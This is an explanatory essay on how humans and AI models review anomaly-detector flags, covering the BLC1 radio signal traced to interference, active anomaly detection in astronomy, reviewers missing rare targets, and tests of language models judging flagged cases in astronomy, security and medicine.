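Human reviewers have to decide whether a flagged input is interesting, think of things that could have caused it, collect evidence the detector never received, and choose how much time and money to spend on it. One radio signal from 2019 required all of this work, which two papers document in detail.

### A signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

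In April 2019, astronomers pointed the Parkes radio telescope in Australia at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, to study its flares. Breakthrough Listen recorded the same observations and searched them for transmitters. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software found 4,172,702 narrow signals in 26 hours of data on the star and the comparison scans. Comparing the scans on and off the star left 5,160. Further filtering and two rounds of inspection by eye left one, which the team called BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1".

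BLC1 was less than 4 hertz wide and lay near 982 megahertz, in a band for aircraft navigation. No registered transmitter within 1,000 kilometres used that frequency. The signal's frequency drifted smoothly, as it would if the transmitter were on a rotating or orbiting body, and the signal appeared in five half-hour scans of the star over about five hours. The team couldn't find it in the comparison scans, apart from a faint, non-drifting trace in the last one.

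The comparison was weaker than usual because the flare study had set the schedule. The OFF scans lasted only five minutes and pointed at quasars, whose strong radio emission adds noise. Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, calculate that this made a signal in them about three times harder to see. BLC1 was about 18 times stronger than the noise, so it should still have been visible.

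They then checked possible causes. The telescope's logs showed normal operation. A car or plane fast enough to produce the drift would have gone past too quickly, and a satellite's drift would have changed too fast. An asteroid had passed within a degree of the star that day, but a transmitter on it would have drifted the other way. A transmitter on a planet of Proxima Centauri could have produced a drift of about the right size. Each explanation they ruled out made a distant transmitter seem slightly more plausible.

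The team observed the star again on three days in November 2020 and for 12 hours a day over five days in 2021. They found nothing at that frequency, but, as with Ma's eight candidates, this didn't settle the matter.

### The evidence that settled it

Sheikh and colleagues also searched about 7,000 older recordings from the same receiver, along with the rest of the Proxima campaign. They found five fainter signals at the same frequency on other days, and at least three of them also appeared in OFF scans.

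Next they searched other frequencies for signals that had drifted in proportion to BLC1 at the same time. They found 111 matches, of which 36 looked strikingly like BLC1 over the whole session. Another 27 signals were mirror images that drifted in the opposite direction. All 63 appeared in OFF scans, so they were interference.

The spacing of these signals linked them to BLC1. Digital electronics keep time with oscillators, and when signals mix in a circuit, they can produce copies at sums and differences of multiples of their frequencies. BLC1 and three lookalikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 megahertz, were separated by whole multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, which fits a common type of clock oscillator. Two other groups of lookalikes had the same spacing. The lookalikes at 712 and 856 megahertz also appeared with four of the five fainter signals, and were mostly missing when there was no signal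 at 982 megahertz.

This is much stronger evidence than the failed re-observations, because a transmitter at another star would be unlikely to share a clock with interference near Parkes. It doesn't identify the device, which the team left to future work. It also means BLC1's brightness happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's schedule. That would be a remarkable coincidence for a single signal, but there may have been hundreds of these mixing products, and the filter selected the one that matched the schedule.

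This evidence lay at other frequencies and on other days, so an anomaly score for the recording at 982 megahertz could not have supplied it. A more sensitive detector would only have confirmed that BLC1 was unusual. The search software had already detected the 111 matches, but the ON/OFF filter had discarded them as interference. The team could go back to them because the catalogue of rejected signals still existed.

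MacMahon and Czech recall an "all-hands-on-deck" effort, during which the team also had to consider how much evidence it would need before announcing a detection. Sheikh and colleagues turned their steps into a ten-point checklist, now the programme's standard, and a later tool automates the search for lookalikes. Few teams could investigate each of 20,000 candidates this thoroughly, so most flagged cases get only a quick look.

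### Teaching the ranking what is interesting

Many of those quick looks are wasted on faults. In one study by SNAD, a team that searches sky surveys for unusual objects, 68 percent of the outliers were bogus light curves. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *SNAD*, therefore call anything with a high score an outlier and keep "anomaly" for objects of scientific interest. What counts as an anomaly depends on the person and the project. A supernova specialist may overlook an odd feature in a pulsating star that another astronomer would spot at once. The SNAD team later searched for image faults on purpose to build a training set, so the faults counted as anomalies in that project.

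Active anomaly detection adjusts the ranking to such preferences. The algorithm proposes an object, a person labels it, and the algorithm updates the scores before proposing the next one. In *SNAD catalogue of M-dwarf flares from the Zwicky Transient Facility* (2024), the expert answers yes or no to the question "is this anomaly scientifically interesting to you?"

*Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues, 2019) starts from an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random until objects are alone in a cell. Unusual objects need fewer splits, so they score higher. An object's score is a weighted sum over the cells it lands in, one per tree, and all the weights start out equal.

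In each round, the expert sees the object with the highest score. If the answer is yes, the weights stay the same and the next object comes up. If the answer is no, the algorithm looks for new weights that put the labelled anomalies above a threshold and the labelled ordinary objects below it. It does this by minimising the sum of how far each labelled object falls on the wrong side, plus a penalty for moving far from the original weights. This lowers the scores of the rejected object and of objects that share its cells.

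About 4 percent of the 7,223 simulated light curves were anomalies. In their first 145 proposals each, the plain forest found 11 anomalies and the active version found 117. The gain was smaller on 1,999 real records from a supernova catalogue. Two supernova experts judged 40 proposals from each method and accepted 6 from the plain forest and 11 from the active one.

According to a footnote, one of those 11 seemed anomalous only because of faulty measurements. The published lists share only one object, so the active version's 40 proposals left out five of the six anomalies that the plain forest had found. Three of those five were superluminous supernovae, which are at least ten times brighter than ordinary ones. Five of the active version's finds belonged to a single faint, red type. In this one small run, feedback produced more finds but less variety, much as retraining did for the auditors'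 ledgers.

### When a label changes a score

Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, let the user grade objects from 0 (boring) to 5 (fascinating). A second model learns from these grades to predict a grade U for every other object. If S is the original anomaly score, the new score is

S × tanh(δ − 1 + arctanh(0.1 + 0.85 × U/5)), with δ = exp(d/d₀)

Here d is the distance from the object to the nearest graded one, and d₀ is the average of such distances. The function tanh levels off at 1, and arctanh is its inverse. An object that the user grades 0 keeps 10 percent of its score, while one graded 5 keeps 95 percent. An ungraded object with a predicted grade of 0 keeps 63 percent at half the average distance and 95 percent at the full average distance. Objects far from any that the user has graded are therefore ranked mostly by their original scores.

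The multiplier never exceeds 1, so feedback can only lower scores, and an object moves up the list only when others move down. If the detector gives a strange input a score near zero, as an autoencoder can, grading will not bring it to the top.

Lochner and Bassett tested this on 61,578 galaxies. At least 40 volunteers had already classified each galaxy and said whether anything about it looked odd. Using those answers to grade the 200 highest-scoring galaxies roughly doubled the number of interesting anomalies among the first 100 in the list.

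*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) shows how much the choice of method matters. It compares Astronomaly with its successor Protege and with SNAD's PineForest, which replaces the trees that are worst at separating labelled anomalies from ordinary objects. Each method proposed 100 objects and learned from the answer to each one.

| Method | Variable stars among 100 light curves | Merging or disturbed galaxies among 100 images |
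|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

The method that performed best on light curves performed worst on images. After Astronomaly had learned from 100 light curves, 97 of the next 100 it recommended were artefacts.

Sreejith and Nichol also measured the effect of feedback on 50 known RR Lyrae stars, which are a type of pulsating star. They excluded these stars from the 15 examples they gave each method. After 100 further labels, the share of the 50 stars that ranked in Protege's top 100 rose from 4 to 96 percent. The share rose from 58 to 98 percent for PineForest, but only from 4 to 6 percent for Astronomaly. All of these targets were known kinds of object, so the tests show how well a method learns a preference but give little evidence of whether it would find something nobody has thought of.

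A person can see that an anomaly is interesting without knowing what caused it. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) describes one example, SAURON, a lopsided ring of radio emission found with Astronomaly. Its physics is still undetermined.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

All these methods treat the reviewer's answer as correct, but psychologists have good evidence that people often miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiments on this, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent and the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* finds the same tendency when people look for several kinds of target at once.

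Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, gathered 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They describe a consistent pattern in this research: when targets are rare, people can still tell them from non-targets but demand more evidence before saying yes.

If the evidence a reviewer sees follows the two bell curves of the running example, three standard deviations apart, then going from 7 to 30 percent misses cuts false alarms from about 6 percent to 0.7 percent. When 1 percent of images contain a target, a reviewer who wanted only to minimise total errors would flag even fewer images and miss about half the targets. The shift is therefore reasonable if both errors are equally bad, but it does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with a tumour or a bomb.

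Reviewers may miss rare targets more because their attention drifts than because they are cautious about reporting them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of displays, and they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. A bored reviewer needs a break, whereas correcting caution requires changing how common the reviewer thinks targets are.

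Experience doesn't seem to help much. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, though these are maximums, not averages.

These results may not carry over fully to reviewing flagged spectrograms. In most of the experiments, people searched for a small target in a crowded display, whereas a reviewer usually sees one candidate in the middle of a plot and has to classify it. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people's judgments also depended on feedback. People became stricter about a rare category if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without that information, they became more lenient and began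 to count doubtful cases as members of the category.

Radio astronomers never learn that they have missed a transmitter, so they might drift towards accepting too much. The 2,000 cases that passed the first look in Pardo's search all turned out to be worthless, but this is only weak evidence of such a drift because a first look is supposed to be lenient.

Security analysts face a related problem called alert fatigue. Axelsson suspected that his security officer would soon ignore a system that mostly raised false alarms. The experiments on rare targets make this plausible, but they don't show how quickly it would happen, because a student looking for letters for an hour is in a different situation from an analyst who has read alerts for a year.

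Reviewers may also defer to the software. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and cues from AI among the influences on how people search for rare targets. A flag is such a cue because it suggests that something is there. A ranked list adds another, since a reviewer who knows the ranking may give less thought to the 1,900th case than to the tenth. Ishida's team took a sensible precaution by choosing experts who had not helped develop the algorithm.

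### What reduces the misses

Researchers have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at made no difference, and making them wait before answering didn't remove the effect. A second reader helped in one study but not in another. Asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target eliminated the effect, but it produces a false alarm for every image without a target. When a follow-up study then asked people whether the item they chose was the target, the misses returned.

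Adding known targets to the real work has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-shaped figures in 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. In another block of 250, they added 50 displays with feedback. For about half of the students, all 50 contained a T, and for the rest, 25 did. With these additions, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. They also took about 3.0 seconds to decide that a display had no target, up from 2.8. An earlier version of the method had raised false alarms as well as detections.

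Later experiments in the same paper suggest that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at items that resembled the planted ones, but didn't inspect more items. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted that kind.

Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. A radio team could likewise add simulated signals to the items its reviewers check. Adding thin slanting lines should help reviewers notice similar lines, but it may do little to help them notice a signal with a shape nobody thought to simulate.

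### Second opinions

Reviewers can judge the same image differently when they look at it again. Sreejith used Protege and then PineForest to choose 10,000 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope, inspected them, and picked out 799 unusual objects. Sreejith and a colleague then re-examined these 799 in more detail.

| First label | Objects | Kept that label | Moved or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
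| Gravitational lens | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Ring galaxy | 214 | 197 | 17 |
| Collisional ring galaxy | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| One-sided, jellyfish-like galaxy | 66 | 52 | 13, plus 1 uncertain |

A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant one into arcs or a ring, so it's easy to confuse with a ring galaxy. On the second look, reviewers relabeled five supposed lenses as ring galaxies and four supposed ring galaxies as lens candidates. The table shows that quick labels are unstable, and an active method would have learned from them. It doesn't measure disagreement between independent experts, because the first reviewer also took part in the second look.

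The second review covered only the 799 objects, so it can't show how many unusual galaxies the first review missed among the other 9,201 images. A second review also doesn't always help. Both reviewers kept one lens candidate that another team had already studied using distance measurements and a lens model. That study suggests the object is two unrelated galaxies along the same line of sight.

### Review as a second detector

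Human reviewers have their own recall and false positive rate, and the recall of the whole system is the detector's recall multiplied by the reviewers' recall on the cases they receive. In the running example, the detector has a recall of 29.5 percent with a budget of 2,000 cases. If reviewers miss 30 percent of the interesting cases that reach them, the system finds only about 21 percent of all interesting cases.

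A team with money for another 2,000 reviews could have a second reviewer check the same cases, or have one reviewer look further down the list. If two reviewers made independent errors and a case needed only one of them to flag it, together they would miss 9 percent, and the system's recall would rise to about 27 percent. One reviewer checking 4,000 cases would raise it to about 25 percent. In practice, two people tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the advantage of adding a second reviewer could easily disappear.

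The same correction applies to null results. Painter's limit of 0.38 percent of nearby stars assumed that the search missed no transmitters. If the people who inspected the plots had missed 30 percent of real signals, the limit would be about 0.54 percent.

Injection tests can measure this loss if the simulated signals reach the reviewers' final verdict and the reviewers don't know which plots are simulated. Many tests stop earlier, at the review list. Simulated signals also make targets seem more common, which improves the performance the test is meant to measure. A team that removes them after the test should expect its reviewers to do worse than the test suggested, which is a good reason to leave them in.

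## Can other AI systems interpret the flagged cases?

The investigation of BLC1 mostly involved searching old recordings, comparing signals and doing arithmetic on their frequencies. Software can do all of that, although people decided what to look for. Researchers have since tested how much of this work AI systems can take over, both in astronomy and in fields where answers are easier to check.

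### Have we seen this before?

An astronomer who finds a strange signal first wants to know whether anything like it has appeared before. *A Deep Neural Network Based Reverse Radio Spectrogram Search Algorithm* (Ma, Croft and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for earlier examples, much as a search engine finds copies of a photograph. The researchers cut Green Bank Telescope recordings into snippets about 715 hertz wide and trained a β-VAE on about two million of them, half containing a signal and half only noise.

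A search uses only the encoder. It turns the strange signal into a code a and each archived snippet into a code b, and the software ranks the archive by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the two codes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The snippets don't include their position in the band, but many transmitters use only part of it. The team therefore divided the band into 1,000 slices and gave each a unique set of small offsets, which the software can add to the codes. With the offsets added, the search favours matches that are close in frequency as well as similar in shape. This option would have hindered the search for BLC1's lookalikes, because the ones that showed it was interference were 80 to 270 megahertz from the original signal.

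To test the codes, the team inserted 1,000 copies of each of 100 different simulated signals into real recordings. They used the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when copies of the same signal have similar codes and falls below 0 when their codes tend to be closer to those of another signal. The β-VAE scored −0.12, which was better than a plain autoencoder (−0.22) and a traditional image-matching method (−0.34) but still negative. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated signals, which blended smoothly into one another. The matches looked convincing by eye, but the team didn't measure what share of the true lookalikes a search finds. They suggest using the tool on signals like BLC1 and plan to extend it from single snippets to whole ON/OFF cadences.

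The tool always returns a best match, even if nothing in the archive resembles the signal, so someone has to decide whether the match is close enough to be meaningful. A poor match might mean that the signal is new to science, but the signal could also come from a recently launched satellite that resembles nothing in the archive.

A good match can also mislead, because the code may not preserve what made the signal unusual. Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the codes, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical, and an extreme version of a familiar signal could look like a perfect match. Retrieval is good at identifying common interference, but a search that finds no match is weak evidence that a signal is special.

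### Models that describe what they classify

Optical surveys look for new objects by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one. What remains may be an exploding star or a fault in the image. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, could tell the two apart. For each of three surveys, they gave the model written instructions and 15 examples. Each example included a new image, an old image, the difference between them and an astronomer's description. The model then classified about 7,200 candidates as real or bogus and explained each answer.

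Gemini's accuracy averaged 93 percent. Specialised networks commonly exceed 98 percent, so Gemini made more than three times as many errors, but those networks need far more labelled examples. Twelve astronomers rated Gemini's explanations for 200 candidates on a scale from 0 (a complete hallucination) to 5 (perfectly coherent), and the average was above 4. The scale measured how well the text matched the images, so an explanation could get full marks for describing a round, bright spot without giving evidence of what had produced it.

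Gemini also rated its own explanations, and low ratings tended to go with wrong classifications. The team added some of these difficult cases to the examples, which raised accuracy on the largest survey from 93.4 to 96.7 percent. They took the added cases from the same collection they used to measure the improvement, so the gain might be smaller on fresh data.

About six months after the first test, the researchers repeated it on the largest survey with the original number of examples. Google had updated the model under the same name, and accuracy had risen to 96.2 percent. Scores like these can therefore go out of date within months. An update could also make a model worse at some task without its users noticing.

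The instructions described the usual faults, such as cosmic rays and misaligned images, so the test gives little indication of how Gemini would handle an unlisted fault. *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them from 2025, on more than 4,100 cases. The problems were harder but also used known classes. The strongest model overall, Gemini 3 Pro, sorted radio galaxies into two shapes with 84.6 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for a specialised network. It sorted light curves into five types with 61.3 percent accuracy, while specialised software has reached 94 percent or more on similar classes.

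Gemini's accuracy rose to 74.6 percent when the team supplied the light curves as tables of numbers instead of plots. Some of its errors therefore came from misreading the plots, and a user can avoid those errors by supplying the numbers.

An astronomer then checked the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers about spectra. On average, 26 percent of these answers rested on invalid physics, such as a misidentified emission line. Invalid reasoning is a bigger problem for anomalies than for ordinary classification, because an anomaly has no known label to compare with the answer, so a reviewer can judge the answer only by its reasoning.

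Breakthrough Listen has begun similar experiments on radio signals. In October 2026 Croft described SETI Bench, a framework that prompts several vision-language models to classify candidate signals from their spectrograms and explain each decision. In preliminary examples, models correctly rejected interference because it was visible in both the ON and OFF scans, and gave that as the reason. The team is testing expert guidance, worked examples and further training, and is measuring precision and recall on simulated signals before using the models widely.

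Croft gives no accuracy figures, and the examples he mentions are fairly easy because the ordinary cadence filter is designed to reject the same interference. A more useful test would use signals that pass the filter, as BLC1 did, and let the models look for evidence elsewhere.

### Agents that search for evidence

Computer security already has tests of this kind. Most alerts from a company's monitoring system are harmless, and someone has to decide which to close and which to pass to an analyst. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, one alert at a time and let it search the surrounding logs. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

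Of five common ways of organising the model's work, even the best missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With one approach, it dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something. Asking the model to review its own answers made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong.

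The team then divided the work among several agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides, and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. With the same underlying model, this system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and passed on 12 harmless ones. On a smaller sample, the first agent did nearly as well alone, so much of the improvement seems to come from gathering evidence more carefully.

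These results overstate the new system's performance. Two rules about web-server errors had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The new system missed four of the five attack alerts from rarer stages of the attack.

A second, more encouraging test used the same instructions on a different recording, with attacks that included password cracking and data theft. The system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms. The designers had not tested the system on such attacks before, but GPT-4.1's training data probably included descriptions of them.

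A newer model did well when it received the relevant evidence instead of having to find it. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98 percent of alerts correctly on one small dataset. On another, it recognised four of five attacks and all 30 false alarms.

Neither test compared the models with analysts working on the same alerts. The closest comparison is between people with and without an assistant. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a 2023 trial in which 149 novices using Microsoft's GPT-4-based assistant were 7 percent more accurate and about 26 percent faster than those without it. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and the participants knew whether they had the assistant.

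### Defects and diseases missing from the examples

Factory inspection allows a more direct comparison with people. In *AD-Copilot*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to compare a photograph of a product with one of a flawless example. None of the product categories in the test appeared in the model's specialised training data. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

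| Question | Expert | Ordinary person | AD-Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 95 | 87 | 74 |
| Where is it? | 92 | 86 | 76 |
| What type is it? | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| What does it look like? | 83 | 71 | 85 |

The model described defects slightly better than the experts, but it was much worse at deciding whether there was a defect. In August 2026, *InspectorGPT* reported almost the same accuracy on the first question, 73.9 percent, for another specialised model. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises the test because a real inspector asks open questions without supplying a list of answers. The list may also help with the descriptions, since a question about what a defect looks like already implies that there is one.

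Larger and more recent models have a similar weakness. *ScreenProof* (November 2026) tested five leading models on layout faults in web pages and apps. When a red box marked the fault, they named it correctly in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. Without a box, they reported faults in 18 percent (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62 percent of real screenshots that had none.

An anomaly detector supplies something like the red box, which should make a language model's job easier. But most flags are false alarms, so the model must also recognise when a flagged input contains nothing of interest, and these tests suggest it often won't.

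Models can be tested on rare medical conditions with NOVA, a collection of 906 brain scans covering 281 disorders. *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, could draw a box around the abnormal area. The model scored 55 out of 100 on a collection of more familiar diseases and 37 on NOVA, though the two collections may differ in other ways. *Wasserstein-Aligned Localisation for VLM-Based Distributional OOD Detection in Medical Imaging* (2026) raised the same model's NOVA score to 43.5 without further training, so 37 wasn't a fixed limit even for that model.

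Finding the abnormal area is only the first step towards a diagnosis. According to *GAZE* (2026), earlier tests of diagnosis on NOVA gave the models the correct written description of each scan, so the models didn't have to interpret the image. GAZE instead gives the model the scan and the patient's history, and lets it use viewing tools and search the medical literature.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared AI models with radiologists on difficult cases. The best model, GPT-5, diagnosed 30 percent correctly, while board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the gap may have narrowed considerably.

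Doctors already know about these rare diseases, and a general model's training data may describe all of them. A model can therefore have learned what an anomaly is even if its instructions or specialised training included no examples of it. These tests only used anomalies that people had already explained.

### Does interpretation need a person?

One view is that other AI systems could interpret the inputs that an anomaly detector can only flag. An anomaly score lacks the information needed to identify a cause, but an agent can collect that information if it can search archives, look up satellite orbits and request new observations. The evidence that settled the BLC1 case was all in stored data. The security agents already do a simpler version of this work. Croft reports that engineers at the Allen Telescope Array are prototyping an "agentic observatory", in which a model turns a scientific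 request into a series of observations and analyses.

One argument against using other AI systems to interpret flagged cases is that a wrong explanation can be convincing. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) warns that general models write fluent inspection reports with incorrect maintenance codes, the wrong level of urgency and references to procedures that don't exist. A reader can look up a maintenance code, but would need expertise to notice a bad argument about atomic physics. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff said that as they delegated more to language models, their main concern shifted from false alarms to attacks they would miss by relying on a model too much.

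Critics can add that nobody has the right answers for truly new cases, so a good record on known causes may not carry over. They can also argue that people must remain responsible for decisions such as blocking a customer's connection or announcing a signal from another star.

Experiments can settle some of this. Researchers can test whether agents gather the right evidence by replaying old investigations with the outcome hidden. BLC1 would be a poor choice because current models have probably been trained on the papers about it. Interference that engineers have traced to its source but never written about would be better. Audits like the one by Ren and colleagues can measure how often explanations are wrong in cases where experts know the right one.

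It is harder to test whether a model can explain anomalies with new causes. Researchers can hold back one known type of anomaly, but they can't make a general model forget what it has read about that type. They can still check what an explanation predicts. For example, the clock explanation of BLC1 predicts related signals at particular spacings, and anyone can look for them. If a model proposes such a check, reviewers can test its explanation without having to trust it. Even a well-written explanation is much less useful if it predicts nothing beyond the flagged input.

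Experiments can measure a model's accuracy and show whether the people who sign off on its conclusions catch its mistakes, but they can't settle who should be responsible for a decision. If those people rarely catch the mistakes, keeping a person in charge gives little protection against errors, although it does provide someone to blame.

Agents can already do much of the interpretation when the cause is known and the records are searchable, at least in the test with unfamiliar attacks, so the claim that interpretation always needs a person looks too strong. There is hardly any evidence on whether agents can interpret cases whose causes nobody has described.

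### Cheap detectors first, people last

Even a model that interpreted every case correctly would be too slow and expensive to examine all the data. Stoppa and colleagues point out that a large language model takes several seconds per image, whereas a specialised network takes milliseconds. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should produce about 10 million alerts a night, and running a commercial model on all of them could cost thousands of dollars. Tsegai's agents do more work per case and cost about 11 cents per alert, so running them on every alert would cost about $1.1 million a night.

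The usual approach is to arrange the systems in layers. A detector that needs little compute examines everything, a model that needs more compute examines what the detector flags, and people examine what the model passes on. Croft proposes this for radio telescopes, with an anomaly detector or a fast specialised network passing cases to a language model.

With the middle layer, the detector can use a lower threshold. In the running example of 10 million inputs, people could check only about 2,000, so the detector found 29 of the 100 interesting ones. Suppose a model checks the flagged cases first and passes on to people 90 percent of the interesting ones and 2 percent of the rest. The detector can then flag 1 percent of ordinary inputs instead of 0.02 percent. As before, assume people miss 30 percent of the interesting cases they see.

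| Stage | Cases it receives | Interesting cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Language model | about 100,000 | 75 |
| Human reviewers | about 2,070 | 67 |
| Accepted by reviewers | | 47 |

Reviewers would accept about 21 interesting cases without the model and more than twice as many with it. The model would cost about $11,000 if it is as expensive as Tsegai's agents.

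Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47, so three layers that each seem fairly reliable can together lose more than half of the interesting cases. This calculation assumes that each share applies to the cases that reach that layer. If the model and the reviewers both struggle with the same unfamiliar signals, recall measured on easy cases will be too high for both.

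The benefit depends even more on how well the model rejects ordinary cases. The lowest false alarm rate on real screenshots in *ScreenProof* was 18 percent. If the model kept that share of ordinary cases, people would receive about 18,000 cases, nine times as many as they could check. Tsegai's agents forwarded only 1.2 percent of harmless alerts, which would be low enough. If the model keeps no more than 2 percent of ordinary cases, it can miss up to about 60 percent of the interesting ones and the team would still do better with it.

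A model's explanations can also influence the people who review its cases afterward. To limit this, the team can have some reviewers judge a case before they read the explanation. The team can also audit the model as it would a detector, by mixing a random sample of the cases it rejected into the review list. The team should repeat its injection tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

*A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations* (2026) recommends keeping the software that finds candidates separate from their interpretation. A team can then try a better interpreter on the same candidates without repeating the search.

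Evidence can also be lost through delay. According to the same paper, raw voltages from FAST's 19 beams could help locate a signal's source, but the telescope holds them only temporarily. The lightweight detector therefore has to trigger saving them on its own, before a slower model or a person has looked at the candidate.
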